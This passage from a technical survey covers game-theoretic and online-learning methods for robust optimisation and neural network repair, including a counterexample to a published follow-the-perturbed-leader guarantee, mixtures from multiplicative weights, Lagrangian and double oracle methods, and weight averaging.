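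The number of solver calls does not depend on m, because each constraint has its own adversary with its own regret bound. It depends on the dimension only through G and D.

The individual decisions can all be bad. In the game g(θ, x) = xθ, with θ and x again between −1 and 1, suppose the solver always returns the decision with the lowest violation at the adversary's current x. It answers a positive x with θ = −1 and a negative x with θ = 1. With T = 100, the step size is 0.2. If the adversary starts at 0.9, it moves through 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to −0.1, and then alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. The solver returns −1 five times and then alternates between 1 and −1. Each of these 100 decisions violates one of the constraints by 1, but their average is −0.04, which violates none by more than 0.04. When the trainer learns online against a worst-case oracle, the best single iterate meets the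 theorem's bound, but here only the average does, so the method works only if the decisions can be averaged.

Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan point out that the binary search for minimising an objective J is unnecessary here if the solver can minimise J subject to the constraints at the current points. These are only some of the robust problem's constraints, so J(θₜ) exceeds the robust optimum by at most the solver's error. If J is convex, the same bound holds for J(θ̄).

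Besancon and Kurtz (2024), in *A Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Oracle-based Robust Optimization*, compare methods for problems with an uncertain linear objective, where the gradient algorithm needs no binary search. Their method moves the decision part of the way towards the solver's latest answer in each round. Its bound also grows as 1/ε², which they describe as the best known rate.

### A robust linear program

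Consider m linear constraints whose coefficients are uncertain:

(aᵢ + Px)·θ ≤ bᵢ for every x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1.

The vector aᵢ holds the nominal coefficients, and the matrix P determines how the K entries of the uncertain vector x disturb them. Ben-Tal and colleagues scale the problem so that ‖θ‖ ≤ 1, and write σ² for the sum of the squared entries of P, which measures the size of the disturbance.

The violation (aᵢ + Px)·θ − bᵢ is linear in x, hence concave, and its gradient with respect to x is Pᵀθ. This gradient has length at most σ, so G = σ, and the unit ball has diameter D = 2. In each round the adversary adds ηPᵀθ to its point and, if the result is longer than 1, scales it back to length 1. The gradient is the same for every constraint, so if all m points start at the same place, they remain equal and the program needs to store only one. To keep the final violation at or below ε, the algorithm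 runs with a tolerance of ε/2 and makes 16σ²/ε² calls to an ordinary linear programming solver. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,600 calls.

One can also solve this problem directly. The worst x in the ball adds exactly ‖Pᵀθ‖ to the left-hand side, so the robust constraint is aᵢ·θ + ‖Pᵀθ‖ ≤ bᵢ, which standard software can handle. The game is useful when the original problem has a special structure, such as network flow, for which much faster solvers exist. The extra term destroys that structure, but the game preserves it because each round requires solving only an ordinary flow problem with slightly different coefficients.

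### Why network inputs break the assumptions

X is often convex. The input region of φ₂, for example, is a box. The requirement that the violation be concave in the input is harder to meet. If it were met, every local maximum over a convex X would be global, and gradient ascent would reach the worst input from any starting point. This does not happen on the ACAS Xu networks, where gradient attacks missed violations of φ₂. Concavity would also make the search for a violating input a convex problem, which is hard to reconcile with the proof that this search is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

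A single ReLU neuron is enough to defeat the algorithm. Let x and θ lie between 0 and 1, with

g(θ, x) = max(0, 2x − 1) − θ.

The choice θ = 1 satisfies the constraint for every x. If the adversary starts at x = 0, it never moves, because the neuron is off for every x below 1/2 and the gradient there is zero. A solver that favors small values then returns θ = 0 in every round, with zero violation each time. The average is θ̄ = 0, which violates the constraint at x = 1 by 1. The adversary's regret stays at 1 per round.

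Concavity can fail in classical problems too. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of a quadratic constraint, ‖Aθ‖² ≤ b·θ + c, with an uncertain matrix A. Squaring makes the violation convex in the uncertain entries of A. They designed their second algorithm for cases like this.

### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

The second algorithm replaces gradient steps with follow-the-perturbed-leader, an online learning method that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2005. The leader is the point of X that would have done the most total damage to the decisions so far. Playing the leader can cause large regret, because a tiny change in the totals may move the leader from one end of X to the other. Kalai and Vempala therefore add random noise to the totals before choosing a point. The noise is uniform over a box that is large compared with the effect of a single round, so one more round shifts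 the box only slightly. As a result, the distribution of the chosen point changes slowly, even though the point may jump.

The violation must be linear in x, of the form g(θ, x) = v(θ)·x + w(θ), but X can have any shape. Each round again has two steps:

1. The adversary draws a random vector p and calls a worst-case oracle for the point xₜ in X that maximises (v(θ₁) + … + v(θₜ₋₁) + p)·x.
2. The solver takes xₜ and returns a decision θₜ that satisfies the constraint there up to ε.

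With several constraints, the adversary does this for each, and the algorithm again returns the average of the decisions.

Linearity is less restrictive than it looks, because X need not be convex. A quadratic function of x is linear in the longer vector that contains the entries of x and all their pairwise products. These vectors form a nonconvex set, which the algorithm allows. Last-layer repair also fits when the property is one linear inequality, because the violation is then linear in the frozen layers' output h(x), which can replace x. The adversary's oracle call then amounts to running a complete verifier on the frozen layers with one new output neuron attached. In theory, the second algorithm can handle network inputs that the first cannot.

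Ben-Tal and colleagues claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm either returns a decision that violates no constraint by more than 4ε or correctly reports that the problem is infeasible. Of the 4ε, the solver's tolerance contributes ε, the regret contributes ε, and the worst-case oracle, which can err by up to ε, contributes 2ε. The number of rounds again grows as 1/ε², with an extra factor of log(m/δ). For the robust linear program, the bound is about K times larger than for gradient steps.

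### The counterexample

Pokutta and Xu refute this claim with a problem small enough to check by hand. The adversary chooses x from the triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1), and the solver chooses θ from the triangle with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0). θ must satisfy x·θ ≥ 1 for every x, so the violation function is g(θ, x) = 1 − x·θ.

No θ meets the requirement. The products of θ with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are negatives of each other, so at least one is zero or negative. The best available decision is (0, 0), whose product with every x is 0.

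The perturbed leader maximises a linear function over a triangle, so it always chooses a corner. If the solver returns the decision with the largest product, it returns θ = (0, 1) for (1, 1) and (2, 1), with a product of 1, and θ = (−2, −1) for (−1, −1), with a product of 3. Every round passes, so the algorithm never reports infeasibility and returns the average of its decisions as a solution.

| Decision θ | Product with (1, 1) | Product with (−1, −1) | Product with (2, 1) | Smallest product |
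|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | −3 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| (−0.4, 0.6), the best possible average | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let λ be the fraction of rounds in which the solver returned (−2, −1). The average is θ̄ = (−2λ, 1 − 2λ). Its product with (−1, −1) is 4λ − 1, which rises with λ, and its product with (2, 1) is 1 − 6λ, which falls. Both equal −1/5 at λ = 1/5, and for any other λ one of them is lower. The smallest product of the average is therefore at most −1/5, regardless of the length of the run or the random draws, while the claimed guarantee would make it at least 1 − 4ε.

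The algorithm also fails on problems that have a solution. If the requirement is only x·θ ≥ 0, (0, 0) satisfies it, yet the same solver still passes every round with the same answers, and the average still violates some constraint by at least 1/5.

### Who sees the random draw

Random play protects a player only against opponents who choose their move before seeing the player's. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks at random breaks even on average against any such opponent, but loses every round to one who waits to see the player's move.

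In the second algorithm, the solver chooses θ after seeing the adversary's draw. Suppose that the adversary draws (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability. If the solver had to choose θ first, the expected product would be 0 for every θ, and the round would fail on average. Because it chooses after the draw, it gets 1 in one case and 3 in the other, an average of 2. The regret bound for the perturbed leader concerns the case where the solver chooses before the draw, but the proof of the 4ε guarantee applies it to the case where the solver chooses after. Ben-Tal and colleagues noticed that the solver's answers depend on the adversary's randomness, but the standard lemma they used allows for dependence only on earlier draws, not on the current round's draw.

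Pokutta and Xu call an opponent anticipatory if its move can depend on the current draw, and non-anticipatory if it can depend only on earlier draws. They argue that writers on online learning often say "adversarial" without specifying which they mean. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing Meta-algorithms in Online Convex Optimization*, Pedramfar and Aggarwal (2026) distinguish three opponents. An oblivious opponent fixes all its losses in advance, a weakly adaptive one reacts to the learner's earlier moves, and a fully adaptive one also sees the learner's current move.

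Pedramfar and Aggarwal restate a well-known theorem that a deterministic algorithm has the same worst-case regret against a fully adaptive opponent as against an oblivious one. An oblivious opponent could have fixed in advance the same losses that the adaptive opponent chooses, and the algorithm would have made the same moves. Online gradient descent is deterministic, so the first algorithm's 2ε guarantee still holds.

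In the counterexample, gradient steps can take the adversary inside its triangle, while the perturbed leader only visits corners. The point (0, 0) lies halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and no θ has an inner product of 1 with it. For any ε below 1/2, no 2ε-feasible decision exists, so the first algorithm must reach a point where the solver reports infeasibility. Otherwise it would return such a decision.

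### Repairing the guarantee

One remedy is to make the adversary deterministic, but a suitable update rule may be hard to find when X is not convex. For quadratic constraints with uncertain matrices, Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan found one by rewriting the search for the worst matrix as a convex problem. Their adversary then takes ordinary subgradient steps, and the number of rounds grows at a rate similar to that claimed for the perturbed leader.

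The solver can also respond to the adversary's whole distribution instead of the point drawn from it, by looking for a θ whose expected violation is at most ε. The distribution depends only on earlier rounds, so the solver can see it without learning which point will be drawn, and the regret bound applies. In the counterexample, if the adversary gives equal weight to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), every θ has an expected product of 0, so the solver correctly reports infeasibility. Methods that train a network against a weighted mixture of constraints work this way, because they give the training oracle all the weights at once.

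With follow the perturbed leader, the adversary has to sample from its distribution because it has no explicit list of weights, and each sample requires a call to the worst-case oracle. If the violation is linear in x, the solver needs only the mean of the distribution, which can be estimated to within order ε from about 1/ε² samples per round. Over about 1/ε² rounds, this takes about 1/ε⁴ oracle calls.

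Pokutta and Xu also prove a guarantee for a game in which both players learn online and each sees only the other's earlier moves. The worst-case violation of the averaged decision exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most the sum of the two players' per-round regrets. The adversary can safely use the perturbed leader because the trainer doesn't see its current random draw. However, the trainer now makes gradual updates instead of using a solver, so it has regret too.

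Ben-Tal and colleagues published the original claim in *Operations Research* in 2015 and have apparently never withdrawn it. Pokutta and Xu object to Theorem 2 of the published version. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan wrote in 2017 that their framework recovers both theorems in the 2015 paper. But the framework's own theorem requires a regret bound that holds for any sequence of decisions, and the perturbed leader has no such bound when the decisions depend on its current draws. Pokutta and Xu's paper, first drafted in 2017, remains a preprint and seems to have no published reply. Later work has mostly used the gradient algorithm. Besancon and Kurtz list only that algorithm in their comparison, and *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Algorithm For Robust Optimization via Stochastic-Gradient Online Learning* (2023) builds on it for convex sets.

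### A verifier also sees the draw

The same mistake is easy to make with the roles reversed. Suppose that in each round the trainer draws a network from some distribution and passes it to a verifier, which returns the worst input for that network. The verifier's answer therefore depends on the draw, and a regret bound that assumes otherwise does not apply.

In the game g(θ, x) = xθ, θ = 0 satisfies every constraint, but a trainer that follows the perturbed leader always draws θ = 1 or θ = −1. The verifier returns x = θ, so the recorded violation is 1 in every round. Anyone who compared this record with the perturbed leader's regret bound, which shrinks to zero per round, would wrongly conclude that no repair exists.

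The bound holds only if the verifier searches for the single input that does the most damage on average across the trainer's distribution over networks. This is harder than checking one network because the verifier must analyse, for example, ten equally likely networks together on the same input.

Mini-batches, the random samples of training data that stochastic gradient descent uses, also make a trainer random. Pedramfar and Aggarwal prove regret bounds for noisy gradients, but only against oblivious opponents. A verifier that reacts to each network is not oblivious, so a trainer that uses mini-batches against it needs a separate argument. The online trainer that faces a worst-case oracle avoids this problem if it computes the exact gradient of the violation at the returned input, because its updates are then deterministic.

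## Training networks against weighted mixtures of constraints

The guarantees so far require the violation to be convex in the weights being trained, so training can change only one layer of a deep network at a time. When training can change every layer, a weaker guarantee holds. It assumes a training oracle and applies to a mixture (a probability distribution over the networks from all the rounds).

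### What fails without convexity

Averaging two last layers could already break φ₂, which joins its inequalities with "or". When hidden layers change, averaging can break even a property made up of plain linear inequalities. Take a small network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and the output

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x).

Suppose the property requires f(1) and f(−1) to be at least 1/2. The weights (1, −1) give f(x) = |x|, which meets the property with 1/2 to spare. Swapping the two neurons gives the weights (−1, 1) and the same function. The average of the two weight vectors is (0, 0), which gives a network that outputs zero everywhere and violates both constraints by 1/2.

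The game may also lack an equilibrium in single networks, meaning a network and an adversary's move that are best responses to each other. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) gives a two-parameter example. The parameters range over a rectangle, three linear constraints are all satisfied only in a triangle inside it, and the objective J is strictly concave. The adversary puts a nonnegative weight on each constraint, and the trainer minimises J plus the weighted violations. That sum is strictly concave for any weights, so its minimum always lies at a corner of the rectangle. Every corner is outside the triangle, so the adversary can always gain by raising the weight of a violated constraint.

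The effect appears even with one parameter. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, with J(θ) = −θ² and the constraints θ ≤ 1/2 and θ ≥ −1/2. The best feasible choices are 1/2 and −1/2, where J is −1/4. For any weights, the trainer's best response is 1 or −1, and each violates one constraint by 1/2. A mixture that draws 1 or −1 with equal probability has the equilibrium property. Its average J is −1, which is better than any single feasible choice, and on average it satisfies both constraints with 1/2 to spare, even though every draw violates one of them.

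### A mixture from repeated training

In *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) show how to find such mixtures. They consider m loss functions L₁, …, L_m with values between 0 and 1. Each might be the error on one kind of corrupted image, or the violation at one input, with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled down. Let τ be the best worst-case loss of a single network, that is, the smallest value of max L_i(θ) over all θ. The training oracle has an approximation factor α ≥ 1. Each round t has two steps:

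1. The adversary gives loss i a weight wₜ[i] proportional to exp(η[L_i(θ₁) + … + L_i(θₜ₋₁)]), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
2. The training oracle returns a network θₜ whose weighted loss is at most α times the smallest weighted loss of any network.

The output is the uniform mixture, which draws each of the T networks with probability 1/T. With η of order √(log m / T), the theorem bounds its expected loss for every i:

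(1/T) Σₜ L_i(θₜ) ≤ ατ + √(2 log m / T).

The proof requires an upper bound on the weighted loss aₜ = Σᵢ wₜ[i] L_i(θₜ) in each round. Some network has all its losses at or below τ, so its weighted loss is at most τ for any wₜ. The oracle returns a network θₜ whose weighted loss is at most α times the minimum, so aₜ ≤ ατ.

It remains to show that the adversary has low regret. Let Wₜ be the sum over i of the exponentials in step 1, before scaling, so that W₁ = m. In round t this sum grows by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(ηL_i(θₜ)), which by Hoeffding's lemma is at most exp(ηaₜ + η²/8). After T rounds the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, exp(η Σₜ L_i(θₜ)). Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

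(1/T) Σₜ L_i(θₜ) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ aₜ + log m/(ηT) + η/8.

The first term on the right is at most ατ. With η = √(8 log m / T) the other two add up to √(log m/(2T)), half the error in the theorem. (The smaller step that Chen and colleagues print, √(log m/(2T)), overshoots their stated error by about 6% in this calculation.)

The argument does not require convexity in θ, because it never averages parameters. It also avoids the concavity condition on the adversary's side, because the adversary adjusts weights instead of inputs, and the weighted loss is linear in the weights however irregular the individual losses are. The oracle receives the full list of weights, so there is no random draw to expose.

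The same proof gives a stronger result. Let τ* be the lowest worst-case expected loss that any mixture of networks can achieve. For any weights, some network in the best mixture has a weighted loss of at most τ*, so τ* can replace τ in the bound. The two values can differ a lot. For example, if the only two networks have losses (0, 1) and (1, 0), then τ = 1 and τ* = 1/2.

The right assumption for repair is that the oracle comes within an additive error ρ of the minimum, not within a multiplicative factor α. If some network satisfies every constraint, τ is zero for the clipped violations. An oracle within a factor α of zero would then have to return a fully repaired network in the first round, when all weights are positive. Chen and colleagues note that their results carry over to additive error, with τ + ρ in place of ατ.

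They also prove a second bound that suits this case, because its error shrinks like 1/T. In additive form it is (1 + η)(τ + ρ) + log m/(ηT), for any η up to 1. With a million losses and η = 1, the last term falls to 0.01 after about 1,400 rounds, whereas the first bound needs about 276,000 rounds for the same error. However, the oracle's own error counts double at this η.

If an oracle with error ρ returns a weighted violation above ρ, the failed run shows that no network satisfies every constraint. With signed violations, such a network would have a weighted violation of at most zero under any weights, so the oracle would have returned a value of at most ρ.

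### Why one network can be harder to find than a mixture

A mixture of networks is awkward to deploy, so it would be useful to convert it into a single network that performs as well. Chen and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard in general, even with an exact training oracle and only polynomially many losses. Their proof concerns selecting items from a list, not neural networks, but it rules out any efficient general method that relies on the oracle alone, unless P = NP.

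The proof starts from set packing, an NP-hard problem where the solver is given d sets of elements from a pool of m and must find k sets, no two of which share an element. The proof translates this into a problem where the solver picks k items and incurs one loss for each element. Each set becomes an item that adds 2/m to the losses of the elements it contains and 1/(km) to all others. Each element also has k decoy items, each of which adds 1/k to that element's loss and nothing to the rest.

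The weighted problem is trivial. For any weights, the solver takes the k decoys of the element with the smallest weight, and no other choice costs less. The worst-case problem is hard. If k disjoint sets exist, picking their items keeps every loss below 3/m. Any other choice either includes a decoy or covers some element twice, and has a loss of at least 4/m. A method that always came within 1/m of the best worst-case loss would therefore solve set packing. (The theorem as printed has k/m, but the proof establishes 1/m.)

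A good mixture is easy to find in the same problem. Drawing an element at random and taking its k decoys makes every expected loss exactly 1/m, which is lower than the worst-case loss of any single choice. But each choice in the mixture has a loss of 1, the largest possible, on one element.

### Experiments on corrupted digits

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with 55,000 images for training. Their networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons. A call to the training oracle was a run of 500 gradient steps on batches of 100 images. There were four separate tasks, each with four versions of every image, including the original in each case:

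- Background: a light grey tint, a gradient or a checkerboard behind the digit.
- Shrink: a 25% reduction in width, in height or in both.
- Pixel: random noise that darkens, brightens or does neither on average.
- Mixed: one corruption from each of the other three tasks.

The weights were implemented in two ways. In the "hybrid" method, each training image appears in one of four versions, drawn according to the current weights. In the "composite" method, all four versions pass through the same network, and each version's loss is multiplied by its weight.

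The first of three baselines trained every network on a single version, the second alternated between versions from one network to the next, and the third used the hybrid method with equal weights throughout. The table gives the worst average cross-entropy loss over the four versions for T = 50, averaged over ten runs. A network that gave every digit a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.3.

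| Method | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version only (best of four) | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Alternating versions | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Equal weights | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Adaptive weights, hybrid | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Adaptive weights, composite | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Output ensemble of the composite networks | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

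Comparing equal weights with the hybrid method best shows the effect of the adaptive weights, because the two methods differ in nothing else. The hybrid method's loss is a third lower on the background task and barely lower on the pixel task. Most of its improvement over the first two baselines comes from training each network on all the versions, which the equal-weights method also does.

On all four tasks, averaging the outputs of the 50 networks instead of drawing one of them lowers the loss more than the adaptive weights do. The ensemble's worst-case loss is between 0.19 and 0.34, compared with 1.25 to 1.31 for the mixture. A separate theorem covers averaging when the loss is convex in the network's output.

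The theorem on mixtures does not strictly apply to these runs, because the proof needs losses between 0 and 1 and cross-entropy has no upper limit. The weights still converged, and independent runs reached the same final weights. When Chen and colleagues made η nearly five times as large as the theory prescribes for T = 50, the weights converged sooner and the losses fell further.

Cotter and colleagues repeated the task with a procedure that takes less computation. They trained one network for 50,000 steps instead of a new network in each round, adjusting the weights as they went and saving a snapshot every 500 steps. The uniform mixture of the 100 snapshots had test error rates of 1.96% to 2.15% on the four corrupted data sets. The last snapshot of ordinary training on all the data did better, with 1.75% to 1.92%, presumably because the mixture includes poor networks from early in training.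 When they used a linear program to find the best mixture of the snapshots, all the weight went to a single snapshot, with error rates of 1.62% to 1.67%.

### Keeping the network good at its task

Repair also has to preserve the performance loss J. One option is a binary search over a limit J(θ) ≤ t, as in the convex methods. Cotter and colleagues instead build J into the game through the Lagrangian,

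ℒ(θ, λ) = J(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λ_m g_m(θ),

where the multipliers λᵢ are nonnegative and add up to at most R. Unlike the weights in the previous game, they need not add up to a fixed total, so the adversary can set them all to zero when the constraints hold.

The run starts with λ = 0. In each round the training oracle returns a network θₜ that minimises ℒ(θ, λₜ) to within ρ. The adversary then takes a gradient step. The gradient with respect to λ is simply the list of violations, so λᵢ rises if θₜ violates constraint i and falls otherwise. A projection keeps the multipliers within their limits. If G bounds the length of the vector of violations, then after T rounds neither player could have gained much from a different fixed choice. The two possible gains add up to at most

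ε = ρ + RG√(2/T).

Cotter and colleagues show that the uniform mixture of θ₁, …, θ_T has an expected J within ε of the best feasible network's. Its expected violation of any constraint is at most ε/(R − |λ̄|), where λ̄ is the average of the multipliers and |λ̄| is the sum of its entries.

Both claims follow from comparing the adversary's play with a fixed alternative. For the first claim, taking λ = 0 as the alternative shows that the average J is at most ε above the minimum of ℒ(θ, λ̄) over θ. A feasible network has no positive violations, so its value of ℒ(θ, λ̄) is at most its J.

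For the second claim, let v > 0 be the largest expected violation, and let the alternative put the whole allowance R on that constraint. Its value is then Rv plus the average J. The mixture's value under λ̄ is at most |λ̄|v plus the average J. The two values differ by at most ε, so (R − |λ̄|)v ≤ ε.

The second bound is useless if the multipliers use up their whole allowance. A margin prevents this. Suppose some network satisfies every constraint with γ to spare, and let B be the difference between the largest and smallest possible values of J. That network's Lagrangian under λ̄ is at most its J minus γ|λ̄|. Comparison with the mixture's J then gives

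|λ̄| ≤ (B + ε)/γ.

With B = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the multipliers add up to at most 10.5 on average. Setting R = 21 then limits the expected violation to about 0.005. With γ = 0.01, R has to be ten times as large, and keeping ε at 0.05 takes a hundred times as many rounds. If the constraints are only just satisfiable, no value of R is certain to be large enough.

In practice, people often run this algorithm and keep only the last network, which may violate the constraints. In a fairness task in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024), the networks kept moving in and out of the feasible region. Even after the training accuracy had settled, they violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations.

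They also give a reason why single networks often do well anyway. Many losses are convex in the network's outputs, though not in its weights. If the class of networks can approximate every function in a suitable convex set to within ν, then any network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers has constraint values within order √ν of those of the ideal function. The result assumes exact minimisation and constraints that are convex in the outputs. φ₂ does not meet the second condition because its violation is concave in the scores.

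### From a finite list to a whole region

The adversary cannot keep a separate weight for every input in X. Chen and colleagues extend their theorem to infinite families by letting the adversary take gradient steps on the uncertain parameter. This extension requires the loss to be concave in that parameter, which again rules out most network inputs.

A fixed grid is the simplest alternative. Suppose every input lies within a distance r of one of m grid points, and the violation changes by at most c per unit of distance for every network in the mixture. Then the mixture's expected violation anywhere in X is at most cr above its worst value on the grid. The number of rounds depends on m only through log m, so the grid can be very fine. A grid with 100 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has ten billion points, but the bound requires only about 17 times as many rounds as for four losses.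 However, each round involves ten billion losses, and c can be large for a deep network.

Random samples require less computation than a grid but can miss rare inputs. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier and studies when constraints that hold on the sample also hold for nearly all new data. In one example, θ should be as close to 1 as possible subject to θ ≤ x for every x between 0 and 1, so the right answer is 0. Given only a sample, the best choice of θ is the smallest x drawn. With N uniform samples, the error shrinks like 1/N. If values near zero are exponentially rare, it can shrink as slowly as 1/log N, so a million samples still leave an error of around 0.07. A worst-case oracle would return x = 0 on its first call.

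The double oracle method uses such an oracle to build the list as it goes. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced it in 2003 for finite games, and Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, extended it to infinite ones. Applied to repair, it keeps a pool of networks and a pool of inputs, and repeats three steps:

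1. A linear program solves the game restricted to the two pools. It returns a mixture p of the networks and a set of weights q on the inputs.
2. The training oracle finds a network with the lowest average violation under q, and the verifier finds the input with the highest average violation under p.
3. Both answers join their pools.

Like the accumulate-and-retrain loop, the method keeps every counterexample, but it also weights them and keeps the old networks. The two answers in step 2 give upper and lower bounds on the value of the full game. If the verifier's input has an average violation of at most ε, the mixture p is ε-feasible in expectation on all of X. If the trainer's best network still has a positive average violation under q, no network satisfies the property. The method stops when the gap between the two bounds is small enough.

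Adam and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many iterations for any positive tolerance, provided that the violation is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. Their proof doesn't require convexity, but it gives no convergence rate. The final mixtures in their experiments were small. For one game with a complicated payoff surface, the mixture had four points.

In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) use a simple game to show why the missing rate matters. Two players each name a whole number below n. The larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. Both players should name the largest number allowed. But the best response to a pool of numbers is never more than one above the pool's maximum, so from a random start the double oracle method raises that maximum by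 at most one per iteration and needs on the order of n iterations. When n = 2ᵏ, the game can be described in length proportional to k, so the number of iterations is exponential in the size of the problem. For a fixed error, multiplicative weights would need a number of rounds proportional to k, though each round would have to update 2ᵏ weights. Zhang and Sandholm add that the double oracle method is usually fast in practice and often needs only tens or hundreds of iterations, even in very large games.

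### A trainer that learns online without convexity

In the methods above the adversary learns and the trainer responds. The trainer can also be the online learner, even without convexity, if it has a training oracle. Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, use follow-the-perturbed-leader for this. In each round the trainer draws a vector σ of random numbers from an exponential distribution and asks the oracle for

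θₜ = the minimiser of ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₜ₋₁(θ) − σ·θ.

So it retrains on all past losses plus a random linear term.

Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) prove in *Online Non-Convex Learning* that no deterministic algorithm has vanishing regret on general non-convex losses, so some randomness is unavoidable. An adversary who can predict the algorithm's next choice can place a narrow spike of loss there, and some other point will avoid most of the spikes.

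The usual way to stabilise a learner in the convex case is to penalise the size of θ. Agarwal and colleagues explain why this fails for a ReLU neuron max(0, wx). For a positive x, the neuron is off whether w is −1 or −0.000001, so pulling w towards zero does not make the output less likely to flip.

The linear noise works for a different reason. In one dimension, increasing σ moves the minimiser to the right. If σ increases by twice the largest slope of the losses, the minimisers with and without the newest loss both move to the right of where either was before. Since the set of parameters is bounded, these moves can cover only a limited total distance, so for most values of σ, adding one more loss barely changes the minimiser. The proof for many parameters varies the noise one coordinate at a time.

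Agarwal and colleagues obtain a regret of order T^(2/3), times a polynomial in the number of parameters d. Suggala and Netrapalli improve this to d^(3/2)√T, which is the best possible dependence on T. By this bound, an ACAS Xu network with about 13,300 parameters would need roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ rounds to reduce the regret per round to 0.01, even with every other constant set to 1. The oracle may be inexact, but its error has to shrink as T grows.

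If both players follow the perturbed leader, the pair of moves from a randomly chosen round is an approximate equilibrium in expectation. The adversary's oracle must find the input that maximizes the total damage to all earlier networks plus the adversary's own random term. A verifier that attacks the current network cannot simply replace this oracle, because it would reveal the trainer's random draw to the adversary.

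### Gradient descent as a training oracle

Every guarantee for deep networks in this section assumes a training oracle, and nobody has shown that gradient descent is one. Suggala and Netrapalli justify the assumption by the practical success of stochastic gradient descent. Chen and colleagues say they have no guarantee for network training and assume an approximation factor. Cotter and colleagues call their oracle assumption "unrealistic" and say the gradient method they use instead has no guarantees on a non-convex problem.

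If the list of losses is finite, one can measure each loss directly on each network, so a bad oracle cannot make a bad mixture look good. But a bad oracle does invalidate the comparison with the best achievable loss. A high weighted loss may mean that no repair exists, or only that training got stuck, so it no longer proves infeasibility.

Recent theory has weakened the assumption only in special cases. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) still uses a non-convex optimisation oracle for one of its results and notes that the oracle may be computationally intractable. *Tilted Convexity and an Exact Offline-Online Separation* (2026) gives a polynomial-time online algorithm for a restricted class of losses that includes non-convex ones. Its regret grows like DG√T, but is measured against a weaker benchmark than the best fixed choice. Using this algorithm for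 repair would first require showing that a network's violation function belongs to the restricted class.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) gives the closest result for actual networks. It shows that when two networks play a game by alternating gradient steps, they reach an ε-approximate equilibrium with high probability over the random initial weights, and the number of steps grows only with log(1/ε). The networks must have two layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The game must also be strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's.

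The hidden layers must be extremely wide, with a number of neurons that grows like n³ divided by the input dimension, where n is the number of training examples. For the 55,000 MNIST images, that is about 2 × 10¹¹ neurons if all other constants are 1, whereas Chen and colleagues used 1,024. The game also takes place on a fixed data set, so it resembles weighting a finite list of inputs more than searching a region. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis have a second theorem for players who choose inputs to fixed networks, but it requires those networks to have random weights rather than the trained weights of a network that needs repair.

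## Combining the networks into one by averaging or voting

A mixture limits the violation only on average over the random draw of a network, so a single drawn network can still break a constraint badly. Merging the networks θ₁, …, θ_T into one fixed function avoids the draw. Averaging their outputs keeps the guarantee whenever the violation is convex in the outputs. A majority vote does not need convexity, but it requires more than half of the networks to be right at each input. Averaging the weights has no comparable guarantee for deep networks, although it often works well in practice.

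### Averaging the weights

Equally averaging the weights of the two small networks that compute |x| with their hidden neurons in opposite order gives a network that always outputs 0. Unequal averages can also fail. Suppose the output must be at least 0.5 for x between 1 and 2. Both networks satisfy this, since they output at least 1 there. If the second network's share of the average is s, the merged network computes |1 − 2s|·|x|, which is below 0.5 at x = 1 for every s between 1/4 and 3/4.

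Reordering the neurons of the second network would make its weights equal to those of the first, and averaging the two would then change nothing. A good match is hard to find in larger networks, because a layer of 50 neurons has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings and two separately trained networks rarely compute the same features, whatever the order.

Networks that start from the same weights and do not move far apart largely avoid this problem. Suppose that adding (κ/2)‖θ‖² to the violation makes it convex in θ, so that κ limits how strongly g can curve downwards. Applying Jensen's inequality to the sum gives

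g(θ̄, x) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ g(θₜ, x) + (κ/2) · (1/T) Σₜ ‖θₜ − θ̄‖².

Averaging the networks adds the last term to the bound. If every network stays within a distance r of a common starting point, this term is at most κr²/2, so halving r divides that limit by four. The bound covers networks with smooth activation functions. A ReLU network may have no finite κ, because its slope can drop suddenly when a neuron switches on or off. For a deep network, κ may be too large for the bound to be useful.

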